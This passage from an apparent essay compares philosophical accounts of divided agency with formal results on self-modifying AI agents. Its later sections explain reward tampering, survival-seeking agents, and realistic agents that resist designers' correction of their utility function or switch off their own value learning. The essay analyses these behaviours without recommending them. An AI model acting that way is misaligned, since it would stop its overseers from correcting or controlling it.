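If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability goes back to 0.3. In the escamoles example, the sprinkler corresponds to the automatic aversion to insects, and the rain to your actual values.

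This works only if you have already decided that the aversion isn't one of your values, and commenters raised this problem. One described a sadist who feels good when hurting people but avoids doing it, so both the pleasure and the refusal look like values. Another imagined someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill. The illness may be interfering with the evidence about their values, or they may value singing only when they are well, and their rewards are consistent with either explanation.

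Wentworth thinks this is an ordinary kind of uncertainty. In a statistical model of a gas, someone who knew the velocity of every particle would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature. Similarly, two people with the same rewards could reach different conclusions about their values because they started with different assumptions. The comparison makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the uncertainty about the gas is tiny, whereas one commenter expects that, after full reflection, some people would choose a life of simulated bliss and others would refuse it.

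Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though there were real values to discover, not that such values exist. Wentworth compares values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple doesn't exist, but a viewer can learn where its spots are and predict that they will still be there a moment later.

Wentworth used to think that a person's estimate of their values directly drives each decision. He later gave up this part of his view, because people sometimes do things that they know at the time go against their values. If the estimate produced the action, the two would agree. Someone who looks at their phone at midnight, knowing that they would rather sleep, has an accurate enough estimate but isn't acting on it. This makes the estimate a weaker explanation of moment-to-moment behaviour. It could still have a large effect on slower decisions, such as whether to leave the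 phone in another room or, for an agent that can modify itself, whether to rewrite the habit.

### What a self-model is true or false of

The robot was wrong about itself when it believed its sales brochure, so some fact about its goals must make that belief false. That fact could be its tendency to cross the lawn, in which case the selector holds its goals, or the set of scores in its table, in which case the evaluator does. Either way, the self-model is only an inaccurate description of values held elsewhere.

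Armstrong's definition avoids this by making an agent's reward whatever the agent models itself as having. The agent can then be wrong about what it will do, but not about what it values. That seems too generous, because people who sincerely believe they don't mind being alone, and are miserable alone for years, seem to be wrong about more than their future behaviour. In Ruthenis's model, the planner's account describes the heuristics and can be wrong about them. But Ruthenis also allows that several sets of final values may be consistent with the same heuristics, in which case the heuristics don't determine which account is true. Wentworth suspects that a person's true values, if they exist at all, are something the mind projects, so there may be nothing for an estimate of them to match.

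A self-model can also work as an instruction. When SEAN follows a policy that ranks politeness above convenience, the policy doesn't have to describe anything else in the program, and like a rule of chess, it cannot be false. This is probably the best case for the third candidate, because the agent's own account then determines what the agent does. But a statement the agent uses to rank reasons and choose between options is an evaluator by the definition used here, so the agent's values would be in its self-model only because the self-model had become its evaluator.

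A self-modifying agent can also make a false belief about its goals come true. Suppose the robot believes the brochure and rewrites both its selector and its score table to favour the fastest route. The belief is then true of its successor. If the robot checked the rewrite against its self-model, it would find nothing wrong, even if the successor had kept neither the old habit nor the old scores.

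## The same division in the philosophy of human agency

People can have the delivery robot's problem too. A kleptomaniac steals because he wants to, but he may hate doing it. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how to divide the mind in such cases, and two of the best-known modern answers come from work on free will.

### Wanting and valuing

If freedom is the ability to get what you want, the kleptomaniac who steals seems free, since he wanted to steal. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, keeps this idea of freedom but argues that "what he most wants" has two meanings. It can mean what he values most, or it can mean the object of his strongest desire, which is the desire that moves him to act. The kleptomaniac gets what he most desires, but his own motivation keeps him from getting what he most values.

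Watson's clearest example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value in the injury, not even a small value outweighed by the consequences. If he assigned utilities to outcomes, as the agent with the umbrella does, his opponent's suffering would add nothing to the total utility.

The distinction depends on where a want comes from. Someone may want to eat because they are hungry, or because they judge that they need the nourishment. Wants that come from upbringing can be as independent of judgement as hunger is. A person who sees no justification for staying in their marriage may still recoil from divorce, and even call it wicked, because they grew up thinking that way.

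Watson therefore describes two systems. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, leads them to judge what to do, all things considered. Their motivational system is the set of considerations that moves them to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because if a supposed value never inclined someone to do anything, that would be evidence that they didn't hold it. Similarly, if none of an agent's choices depend on its critic, that is evidence that the critic doesn't hold the agent's values. Such a critic also failed the test set by the defenders of the selector.

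Watson identifies the agent's standpoint with the valuational system, on the grounds that nobody can disown all of it. A person can disown a craving by judging it worthless. They can disown a principle too, but only by judging it against other principles they still accept. Someone who rejected every value at once would have no standpoint left from which to reject anything, and he thinks they would no longer be an agent.

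This shows that an agent needs some values in order to disown anything. It less clearly shows that the agent's values are more truly the agent than the rest of its mind is. People also can't doubt all their beliefs at once, since doubting one belief means relying on others, but we don't usually conclude that a person is their beliefs.

Watson's valuational system also differs from some of the things called evaluators here. A critic in the brain that releases dopamine at the sight of candy scores the candy, but Watson would count its output as appetite. He thinks animals have no valuational system, although the mice and monkeys described earlier have brains that predict reward. He roughly defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as those of a good and defensible life. A set of values like this is an evaluator because it ranks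 options, but it is also close to the agent's own account of its goals.

Watson does not want judgement to replace appetite either. Many people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if their hunger disappeared and they lived on tasteless capsules. An agent that rewrote itself so that every motive came from its judgements could therefore destroy something it judges valuable.

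### Three addicts

Watson was partly responding to Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which identifies a person with the desires they want to act on. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about a first-order desire a second-order desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving, in order to understand her patients, but not want it to move her to act. If she did want that, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire that a particular desire be her will. He thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person. A creature without them is a "wanton", which may reason well about how to get what it wants but doesn't care which of its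 desires moves it. The delivery robot was a wanton before it could examine itself, because it had scores and tendencies but no preference about which should determine what it did.

Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, and tries everything he can think of to resist the craving, but always fails. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded.

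Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict, by forming a second-order volition, makes the desire to refrain more truly his own, so he can sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The willing addict can't say this. His will isn't free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but he has made that will his own and may be responsible for acting on it.

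Watson's account gives much the same verdict about the unwilling addict, provided he judges that he shouldn't take the drug. The case is awkward for the view that values lie in the selector. Its defenders excluded tics by counting only tendencies that find another route when one is blocked, but a craving passes that test. If the addict's dealer moves away, he finds another. The defenders can reply that his resistance is also behaviour and finds new routes too, such as a clinic or a friend who will hold his money. But then the selector contains two robust aims, and they need a reason to call one of them his. He takes the drug every time, so choosing the aim that prevails more often would give the wrong answer.

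### Why the regress matters

Watson objects to Frankfurt that second-order volitions are just more desires. If a person can be indifferent to which of their first-order desires wins, they can be equally indifferent to their second-order desires. Including these in the conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them authority. The same objection applies to third-order desires.

Frankfurt had anticipated some of this. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. For example, someone who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work doesn't need to ask whether they want to want that. Watson replied that Frankfurt was just ruling out the next question arbitrarily. He added that if decisive commitment is what identifies a person with a desire,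 the higher orders are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

Watson thinks Frankfurt has the order backwards. People usually begin by asking which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires to act on. If someone judges that visiting a sick aunt is the best way to spend Sunday, they will also want to act on their desire to visit her rather than their desire to stay in bed. This second-order volition results from the judgement, so it can't be what gives the judgement its special status.

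Frankfurt answered the charge of arbitrariness in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) by comparing decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures twice could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if they are confident that another check would give the same result. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he added that a person who identifies with a desire is satisfied with it, meaning that they have no inclination to change how things stand. Satisfaction isn't another desire, so it doesn't start the series again.

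This is a good explanation of why the series may stop, but a weaker one of why the desire it stops at has authority. The checks on a sum are meant to find its correct total, but Frankfurt's account has no equivalent for desires. Carlsmith's brainwashed lover of paperclips could also be satisfied with the desire for paperclips.

The same objection applies to Watson. If a person can be indifferent to their second-order desires, they can presumably be indifferent to their judgements about what is best. Watson later accepted something like this. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he decided that his earlier account was too rationalistic because it equated valuing something with judging it good. People can judge something worthwhile without caring about it. They can also wholeheartedly do something they don't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling, and not regret it.

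Suppose a retired surgeon thinks that volunteering at a clinic would be the best use of her time but spends it racing motorcycles. Unlike the unwilling addict, she doesn't struggle, and she wouldn't want to lose her love of racing. Frankfurt's account handles her case better because she is satisfied with the desire that moves her. So something that looks like a person's values can differ from how that person ranks their options, even when they rank them calmly and honestly.

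### Acting against one's better judgement

In philosophy, akrasia, or weakness of will, means freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. In a mild case, someone looks at their phone at midnight while thinking they should sleep. In a more extreme case, they have also decided to sleep and still pick up the phone.

This is hard to explain if judging an action best means being most motivated to do it. Donald Davidson proposed that the akratic person makes two judgements. They conclude that sleep is better given everything they have considered, but they also judge, without that qualification, that the phone is better, and they act on the second judgement. Tenenbaum explains in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* that, for Davidson, the action is irrational because the two judgements conflict.

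If Davidson is right, akrasia is a conflict inside the evaluator, and the selector follows one of the evaluator's two verdicts. This is close to Byrnes's view that whatever people do must have seemed desirable to them on balance. But according to Tenenbaum, many philosophers reject Davidson's account, and some think people can act even against their unqualified judgement. He adds that philosophers no longer widely agree that weakness of will means acting against one's best judgement.

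These accounts mostly treat akrasia as a failure of the part that acts, which seems right for the phone example but much less so for Huckleberry Finn.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him. He believes he is helping to steal from Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He thinks he has acted weakly and wickedly.

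Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He points out that all the reasons Huck can give support obeying his conscience. Huck never thinks that he has obligations to a friend or that nobody can own a person. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck just feels sick and paddles more slowly. In Bennett's sense, sympathy is a feeling for someone else, not a judgement about what one ought to do.

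Huck's judgement corresponds to the robot's scores, and his sympathy to its tendency to cross the lawn. The argument from error implies that Huck made a mistake by his own standards when he helped Jim, and Huck agrees. If his selector had followed his evaluator, he would have betrayed his friend. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn*, a 1975 reply in *Philosophy*, points out that on Bennett's view, letting sympathy override judgement is irrational even when the result is good.

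A defender of Watson could say that Huck's conscience was never part of his valuational system. Huck picked up his principles from the people around him and hadn't questioned them, so they resemble the learned horror of divorce. But the person who recoils from divorce judges that divorce would be justified, whereas Huck judges that he ought to give Jim up. And if principles had to be examined to count as values, few people would have many. Even if the defence showed that Huck's conscience isn't his standpoint, it wouldn't show that his sympathy is.

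Bennett doesn't conclude that people should follow their sympathies. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor might be wrong to give in to her pity. Principles can also guide people when they are angry, depressed or selfish. He thinks Huck's real mistake comes afterwards, when Huck decides to give up morality and do whatever comes handiest. It never occurs to Huck that he could keep some principles and change the ones he can't reconcile with his sympathies. Bennett thinks the poet Wilfred Owen did change his principles in this way. Owen went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist after seeing what the fighting did to people.

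This repair differs in kind from any considered for the robot so far. Bennett treats a conflict between feeling and principle as possible evidence that the principle is wrong. The person still has to decide how much weight the evidence deserves, because Bennett does not think sympathy should always override principle.

Bennett's other two examples show how much harm can follow when people put principles above sympathy. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, praised his men for carrying out mass murder while keeping their human sympathies. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division in his mind. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have had no such conflict. He taught that God was right to torment sinners forever, and that the saved would feel no pity for them because pity would not be fitting. In Edwards's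 heaven, feelings conform perfectly to principle, and Bennett considers Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's.

### What Arpaly makes of Huck

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit than Bennett does. She calls cases like his "inverse akrasia", in which someone does the right thing against their best judgement. For Arpaly, an action has moral worth if the agent responds to the features of the situation that make the action right, even if the agent doesn't recognise those features as reasons or approve of being moved by them. If Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to see Jim as a human being and a friend, he is responding to what makes the betrayal wrong, and he deserves praise for it.

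Arpaly makes a similar point about rationality. In a passage that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes, she argues that following one's best judgement can be significantly irrational when acting against it would be only trivially irrational. This can happen when the judgement is badly irrational. For example, a student who fails one exam might conclude that she must never see her friends again. If she keeps going out to dinner because she is lonely, and because the dinners have never interfered with her work, she responds to her reasons better in acting than she did in judging.

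On Arpaly's view, a person's moral character shows in the motives that respond to moral reasons, whether or not those motives pass through deliberation. Neither their deliberate judgement nor whatever happens to move them is privileged as an expression of who they are. This explains why the unwilling addict and Huck seem so different even though both act against their judgement. The addict's craving would continue however good his reasons for stopping, whereas Huck's reluctance responds to a moral reason.

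Huck's case is hard to use for deciding which part holds someone's values. Most readers think his sympathy is better than his conscience, but this doesn't show that it is more his. We could be identifying him with the part we approve of. Himmler's case makes this worrying, because few people would say his stomach cramps expressed the real Himmler and his principles didn't. Arpaly can reply that both parts can express a person, so Himmler deserves blame for his principles despite the cramps. That seems right, but it means her account doesn't pick out a single part. It also depends on facts about which reasons are good, and those may be exactly what an agent's two parts disagree about.

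### A motive that nobody can disown

David Velleman tried to avoid choosing between a person's judgements and their other motives. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he began from the "standard story" of action, in which a desire and a belief cause a movement. He thought this story leaves out the agent's own contribution. He described the problem as one "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in *Agency and Alienation*).

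Velleman's solution was to ask what an agent does and then look for something in the mind that does it. When motives conflict, we think of the agent as considering them and siding with one. Whatever plays this role can't be a motive that the agent might reject on reflection, because the agent is supposed to be the one doing the reflecting. That rules out particular desires, including second-order ones, and particular values. Velleman proposed that a desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role. It drives the reflection and then adds its strength to whichever motive seems to have the best reasons.

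Suppose at midnight the urge to look at the phone has a strength of 6 and the wish to sleep has a strength of 5. If the desire to act for reasons has a strength of 3 and favours sleep, sleep wins by 8 to 6. The unwilling addict's craving might have a strength of 20, so adding 3 to the opposing side isn't enough. He takes the drug even though the desire to act for reasons, which Velleman considers the agent's part, opposed it.

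It is hard to see how anyone could step back from this motive, because a person who asks why they should act for reasons is already looking for a reason. This resembles Watson's argument that nobody can disown all their values, but it goes further, because Velleman needs only one motive and that motive is never subject to its own review.

The motive can't hold a person's values, though, because it has no particular aims. A nurse and a torturer could have it equally strongly and differ only in what they take to be good reasons. It explains what makes an action theirs, but not where their aims come from. Unless the motive can respond to reasons Huck can't state, it also seems to give the wrong result about him, because all the reasons he can see favour turning Jim in.

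The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Velleman among the many writers who followed Frankfurt in trying to explain "full-blooded" human agency, which goes beyond the goal-directed movement of a spider. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the project's starting point, arguing that we should stop looking for the agent among the workings of the mind and recognise the agent's place in the world they live in. On that view, asking which part is really Huck may be a badly posed question, since Huck himself lied to the men. But he would still have to decide whether to change his principles or harden his heart.

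### Whose preferences to serve

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) asked what an outsider should help a divided agent get. His toy agent has an unconscious part, the "master", which wants health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part, the "slave", which controls what the agent does. The unconscious part can't act directly, but it influences the conscious part through pleasure and pain, and by changing which things the conscious part wants for their own sake.

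For example, the unconscious part might make the conscious part obsessed with number theory as a way to gain status. The agent then honestly says that it loves mathematics for its own sake. One day it loses interest and goes into politics, without knowing that its unconscious part now sees a better route to power. The model also explains in another way why people would refuse a machine that kept them in constant pleasure: they would have little chance of gaining status. Dai says that the model leaves out akrasia completely.

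This is similar to Byrnes's picture of an agent whose desires a simple process edits, except that here the editor has aims of its own. The conscious part is the selector, but it also has an evaluator, because it cares about mathematics. Dai considers three ways to decide whose preferences count:

- **The agent as a whole.** The unconscious part's aims then look like the real ones, and the love of mathematics is a means to them. Nobody treats the temporary goals of a subroutine as the goals of the whole program.
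- **The conscious part alone.** Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. This part also runs the agent's daily life, and could even build an altruistic AI before the unconscious part had time to remove its altruism. But its preferences keep changing, so what we served would depend on the day we asked.
- **A compromise between the two.** Dai associates this with the economist Robin Hanson, whose writing inspired much of the model, and says that he doesn't really understand the rationale for it.

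A commenter on Dai's post objected to the first option because the supposed master is really evolution. If part of the brain could choose when to inflict pain to serve its aims, the commenter argued, it would switch pain off under torture, where pain does no good. If the master is evolution, the first option may not serve anyone's preferences. The randomness of the second option didn't trouble the commenter, because people often fall in love through chance events and, on reflection, still want the person they love.

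Another commenter thought there was no right answer and that whoever helps the agent has to choose, much as Carlsmith says about idealised selves. That may be true for an outsider, but it is less helpful to the agent's conscious part if that part learns to rewrite itself, because it could make its present interests permanent and end the other part's influence. The number theorist would then never leave for politics. But a child who did the same at eight might go through life wanting mainly sweets and video games, and would never find out what else they could have come to care about.

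## When an agent will preserve its goals: the formal results

In an influential argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear in any design unless someone counteracts them. One is to turn whatever goals the system has into an explicit utility function, and another is to protect that function from change.

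Omohundro explains the reasoning with a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper. Any change the robot makes to itself affects everything it does afterwards. A faster search routine will help in every later game, while even a small accidental change to its goal will keep doing harm, as judged by its current goal. The robot therefore has reason to study itself closely before it edits anything. It also has reason to write its goal down, because its designers may have left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, where a later edit could easily damage it. It then has to protect the written goal from being changed. Omohundro imagines a malicious arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, after which the agent works against what it used to want.

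An agent with several goals needs a way to weigh them, because goals conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how much each is worth. Omohundro argues that the robot will end up with a utility function, because an agent whose choices don't fit one can lose resources for nothing. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ever improving its situation by its own standards. A self-improving agent can look for flaws that nobody has found yet, whereas competitors and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that somebody is already exploiting.

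The argument doesn't settle which of its three preferences the agent should drop to break the circle. Depending on which one it drops, it will end up liking Memphis, New York, or Chicago best. It can't use its utility function to decide, because it doesn't have one yet. Similarly, the delivery robot could derive a utility function from either its score table or its travel log. Omohundro notes that an agent made of many parts is often irrational overall because its individually rational parts conflict, but this doesn't settle which part's aims the new function should record.

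Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the online post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, describes an AI that at first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does. Once it is clever enough to guarantee its improvements, its values freeze forever. The formal results on goal preservation are about the second stage, when the agent already has a utility function and acts on it.

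### Choosing oneself as one's successor

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a mathematical version of the claim that agents protect their utility functions. In his model, a policy $\pi$ chooses two things after each history $h$ of actions and observations: an action $a'$, and the policy $\pi'$ that will make the next choice. The agent modifies itself whenever it picks a policy other than its present one. It values a policy by

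$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hao),$$

where $u$ is its utility function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\rho(o\mid ha)$ is the probability it gives to observing $o$ next. The same $u$ appears at every step, whichever policy is in charge by then. Hibbard's agent, $\pi^*$, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value, and he proves that the policy it picks is always $\pi^*$.

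The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching from $\pi^*$ to another policy would be strictly better. The value of switching is an average over possible observations, so there must be at least one observation after which the other policy does strictly better than $\pi^*$. But $\pi^*$ also chooses the best available option after that observation, by the same measure, so no other policy can do better there.

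Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had reached a matching conclusion about his Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. As Hibbard notes, the proof must use the machine's current utility function. So the machine can replace that function, but only if it proves that doing so will yield more expected utility, measured by the current function, than keeping it would.

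Under these results, an agent can still learn about the world. Hibbard points out that an agent can't use its present predictions to show that different predictions would be more accurate. The agent corrects its predictions by looking back at what has happened, and his framework already includes this kind of learning.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates its future. In the paper's policy model, each action has two parts, which are something the agent does in the world and the policy it will use next. In the utility model, the second part is instead a new utility function, and the next policy is whichever one is best according to that function.

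In the standard setting, the utility model is no more restrictive, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility to doing whatever that policy does. Armstrong and Mindermann used this construction for their fully rational pair.

Let $u$ and $\pi$ be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let $u'$ and $\pi'$ be the ones in force after an action $a$. The agent then receives a percept $e$, which is whatever the environment sends back. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions:

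$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u'(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. The ignorant and realistic agents use their present function throughout. The hedonistic and ignorant agents both assume that their present policy will keep choosing their actions, while the realistic agent takes into account that the new policy will choose them.

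A hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1, so an agent that makes this change collects 1 at every step, for a total of

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

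With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the total is 10. No policy can do better, because no step can be worth more than 1, and this completes the proof. The result holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how the change will affect its later actions.

In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility. Ring and Orseau (2011) similarly found, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, that when the environment can rewrite an agent's program, a reward-seeking agent comes to resemble one whose only goal is to survive.

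An ignorant agent is indifferent to how it rewrites itself. If two policies differ only in which rewrite they make at one point, the agent expects the same percepts from both, scores them with the same utility function and assumes that its old policy will choose every later action. It therefore assigns both policies the same value, and may either leave itself alone or damage its own circuits.

A realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If its first policy is the best one by the realistic value function, then every later policy will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would choose a worse action after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, choosing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping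 the original policy. An optimal agent won't choose it, so the next policy is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger than Hibbard's. Hibbard showed that one of the best policies leaves itself alone, which is also true of ignorant agents if they change only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues show that all the best policies are safe in their sense, even if the agent breaks ties at random. The agent can still replace its code with a faster version that does the same things, or even adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations it will never reach.

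### Scoring the robot's rewrites

Suppose the delivery robot scores its three rewrites in each of these ways and carries out the highest-scoring one. Rewrite A makes the robot take the path every time, B raises the lawn's score from 4 to 12, and C changes nothing.

The successor's evaluator scores B at 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.8, because the robot will still cross the lawn on nine trips in ten and the new evaluator values each of those trips at 12. The hedonistic robot scores A at only 4.6, because its formula assumes that the present policy will keep choosing the routes. If the robot foresaw how A would change its trips, it would score A at 10 and still prefer B. A robot that foresees the effects and uses its present evaluator scores B at only 4.6, because B doesn't change its trips.

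| Value function | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 4.6 | 11.8 | 4.6 | B |
| Ignorant | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | None preferred |
| Realistic | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 | A |

The realistic robot gives B and C the same score only because the table covers just one rewrite. After B, a realistic successor would want to make its selector follow the new scores and cross the lawn every time. The successor would score that outcome at 12, but the present robot scores it at 4. After C, the successor could still choose A, so a robot that looked further ahead would rank B last.

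All three robots start with the same score table and selector, so we couldn't use the table alone to predict what their successors will be like. We would also have to know which scores each robot applies to the future and what it predicts about itself. This is a problem for the idea that an agent's values are simply the numbers in its evaluator. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss a related case, a chess-playing agent that tampers with the internal meter that records its progress. They think we were wrong about such an agent's goal, because it wanted a high reading all along and winning was only a way to get one. We could say the same of the hedonistic robot, but then its real goal isn't in its score table.

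### What the theorems assume

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent's first policy picks the action with the highest value, which means its selector already follows its evaluator. For such an agent, keeping the policy is equivalent to keeping the utility function, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two holds its values. The delivery robot is different because it ignores its scores when it delivers parcels. In the table of rewrites, we avoided this difficulty by assuming that the robot follows its scores when it edits itself. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that ignores them in both cases.

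The standard of success also favours the view that the evaluator holds the agent's values. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they acknowledge that this makes it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well. The theorem also shows that these agents continue to perform well through any number of rewrites. But the hedonistic agent performs perfectly by the utility function it ends up with, and someone who located its values elsewhere could use a different measure.

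Omohundro's drive therefore doesn't follow from intelligence alone. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent also has to anticipate the effects of its rewrites and judge the future by its present utility function. They assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any time and knows the consequences. They think that overstating its power to rewrite itself does no harm, because an agent that would make none of these rewrites would also make none from a smaller set. They think later work should relax the assumption that the agent knows the consequences perfectly.

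An agent can also keep its utility function and feed it false information. The chess agent, for example, might alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, an agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position of a switch. It can observe the switch or choose to see a fake signal of its own making instead. With the real signal, it can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 per step. It would average only 0.5 with the fake signal, so it keeps watching the real one. Hibbard demonstrates this in two examples and doesn't claim a general proof.

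Goal preservation can cause problems. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended its utility function to improve as it learned, it will have an incentive to switch the learning off. Byrnes's agent, for example, would by default sabotage the process that edits its desires. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may stop exploring. If the delivery robot takes a random route once in a hundred trips to check for changes, and expects those trips to score lower, it has a reason to delete the exploration routine.

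### An evaluator that predicts its own selector

The theorem assumes that an agent knows how its successor will behave. A realistic agent also needs this knowledge, but it could try to learn it. Self-AIXI, a theoretical design that Elliot Catt and colleagues published in 2023, does this by predicting its own actions.

The design is a variation on Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI scores an action by assuming that it will make the best possible choice at every later step. This takes an impossible amount of computation. Self-AIXI assumes instead that it will go on acting as it predicts it will. It considers many candidate policies $\pi$ and gives each a weight $w$ according to how well that policy has predicted its actions so far. The weighted mixture is its prediction of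 itself, $\zeta$, and it takes the action that scores best if $\zeta$ makes all the later choices:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}(h,a).$$

Suppose the delivery robot can leave the depot by a main road worth 7, or by a side street that leads to the fork between the path and the lawn. If the robot assumes it will choose well at the fork, it scores the side street at 10 and takes it. If it instead uses its travel log to predict what it will choose there, it scores the side street at 4.6 and takes the main road.

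If a robot built like Self-AIXI did reach the fork, it would take the path, because it always picks the best-scoring action at the present step. Each trip would improve its prediction of itself. Once it expected to take the path more than half the time, the side street would score above 7. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI. Conditions are needed because a robot that always avoided the fork would never find out that it had improved.

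This kind of self-prediction only partly replaces the foresight in the realistic value function. After rewrite A, the travel log would no longer predict the robot's behaviour well. A robot that had never seen a rewrite, and extrapolated from 900 lawn crossings in 1,000 trips, would expect to keep crossing the lawn after A. It would score A at 4.6, as the ignorant robot does. To do better, it would need to consider policies that change when someone edits the code, and have some reason, before the first edit, to think its own policy might be one of them.

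### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Omohundro listed three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might change its utility function if that function refers to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function is set to zero. It might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use, to save memory. Or it might add a visible desire for revenge to deter its enemies.

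Miller and colleagues develop the third exception. They argue that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to be better by its present function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe what it wants.

Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can be met when other agents respond to the goal itself. Otherwise, if some new behaviour would serve the old goal better, the agent could adopt that behaviour and keep the goal. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything you value unless you change what you value. The scanner would detect pretending, so the best way to protect what you value now is to stop valuing it.

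Bargaining provides a less dramatic case. Two agents must agree how to split $100, and both get nothing if they can't. If one of them visibly changes its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. But if both make the change, neither gets anything. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the other agent has already made it, and that two unmodified agents split the money equally. Then the agent expects

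$$80(1-p)\ \text{if it changes},\qquad 50(1-p)+20p\ \text{if it doesn't},$$

so changing pays only if $p$ is below 0.6.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, and Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. A bargaining partner who inspects the agent's utility function breaks both assumptions. The agent still uses its present utility function to decide whether to change, as the Gödel machine does, even when its successor will have a different one.

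The agent could instead change only its selector, so that it automatically refused any offer under $80. It would then be deliberately giving itself the same problem as the delivery robot. When an offer of $20 arrived, its evaluator would score accepting above refusing, so the agent would have a reason to edit itself and remove the refusal. If the other side expected this, the threat would fail. Changing the evaluator as well makes the threat more believable, because the successor would not want to undo it.

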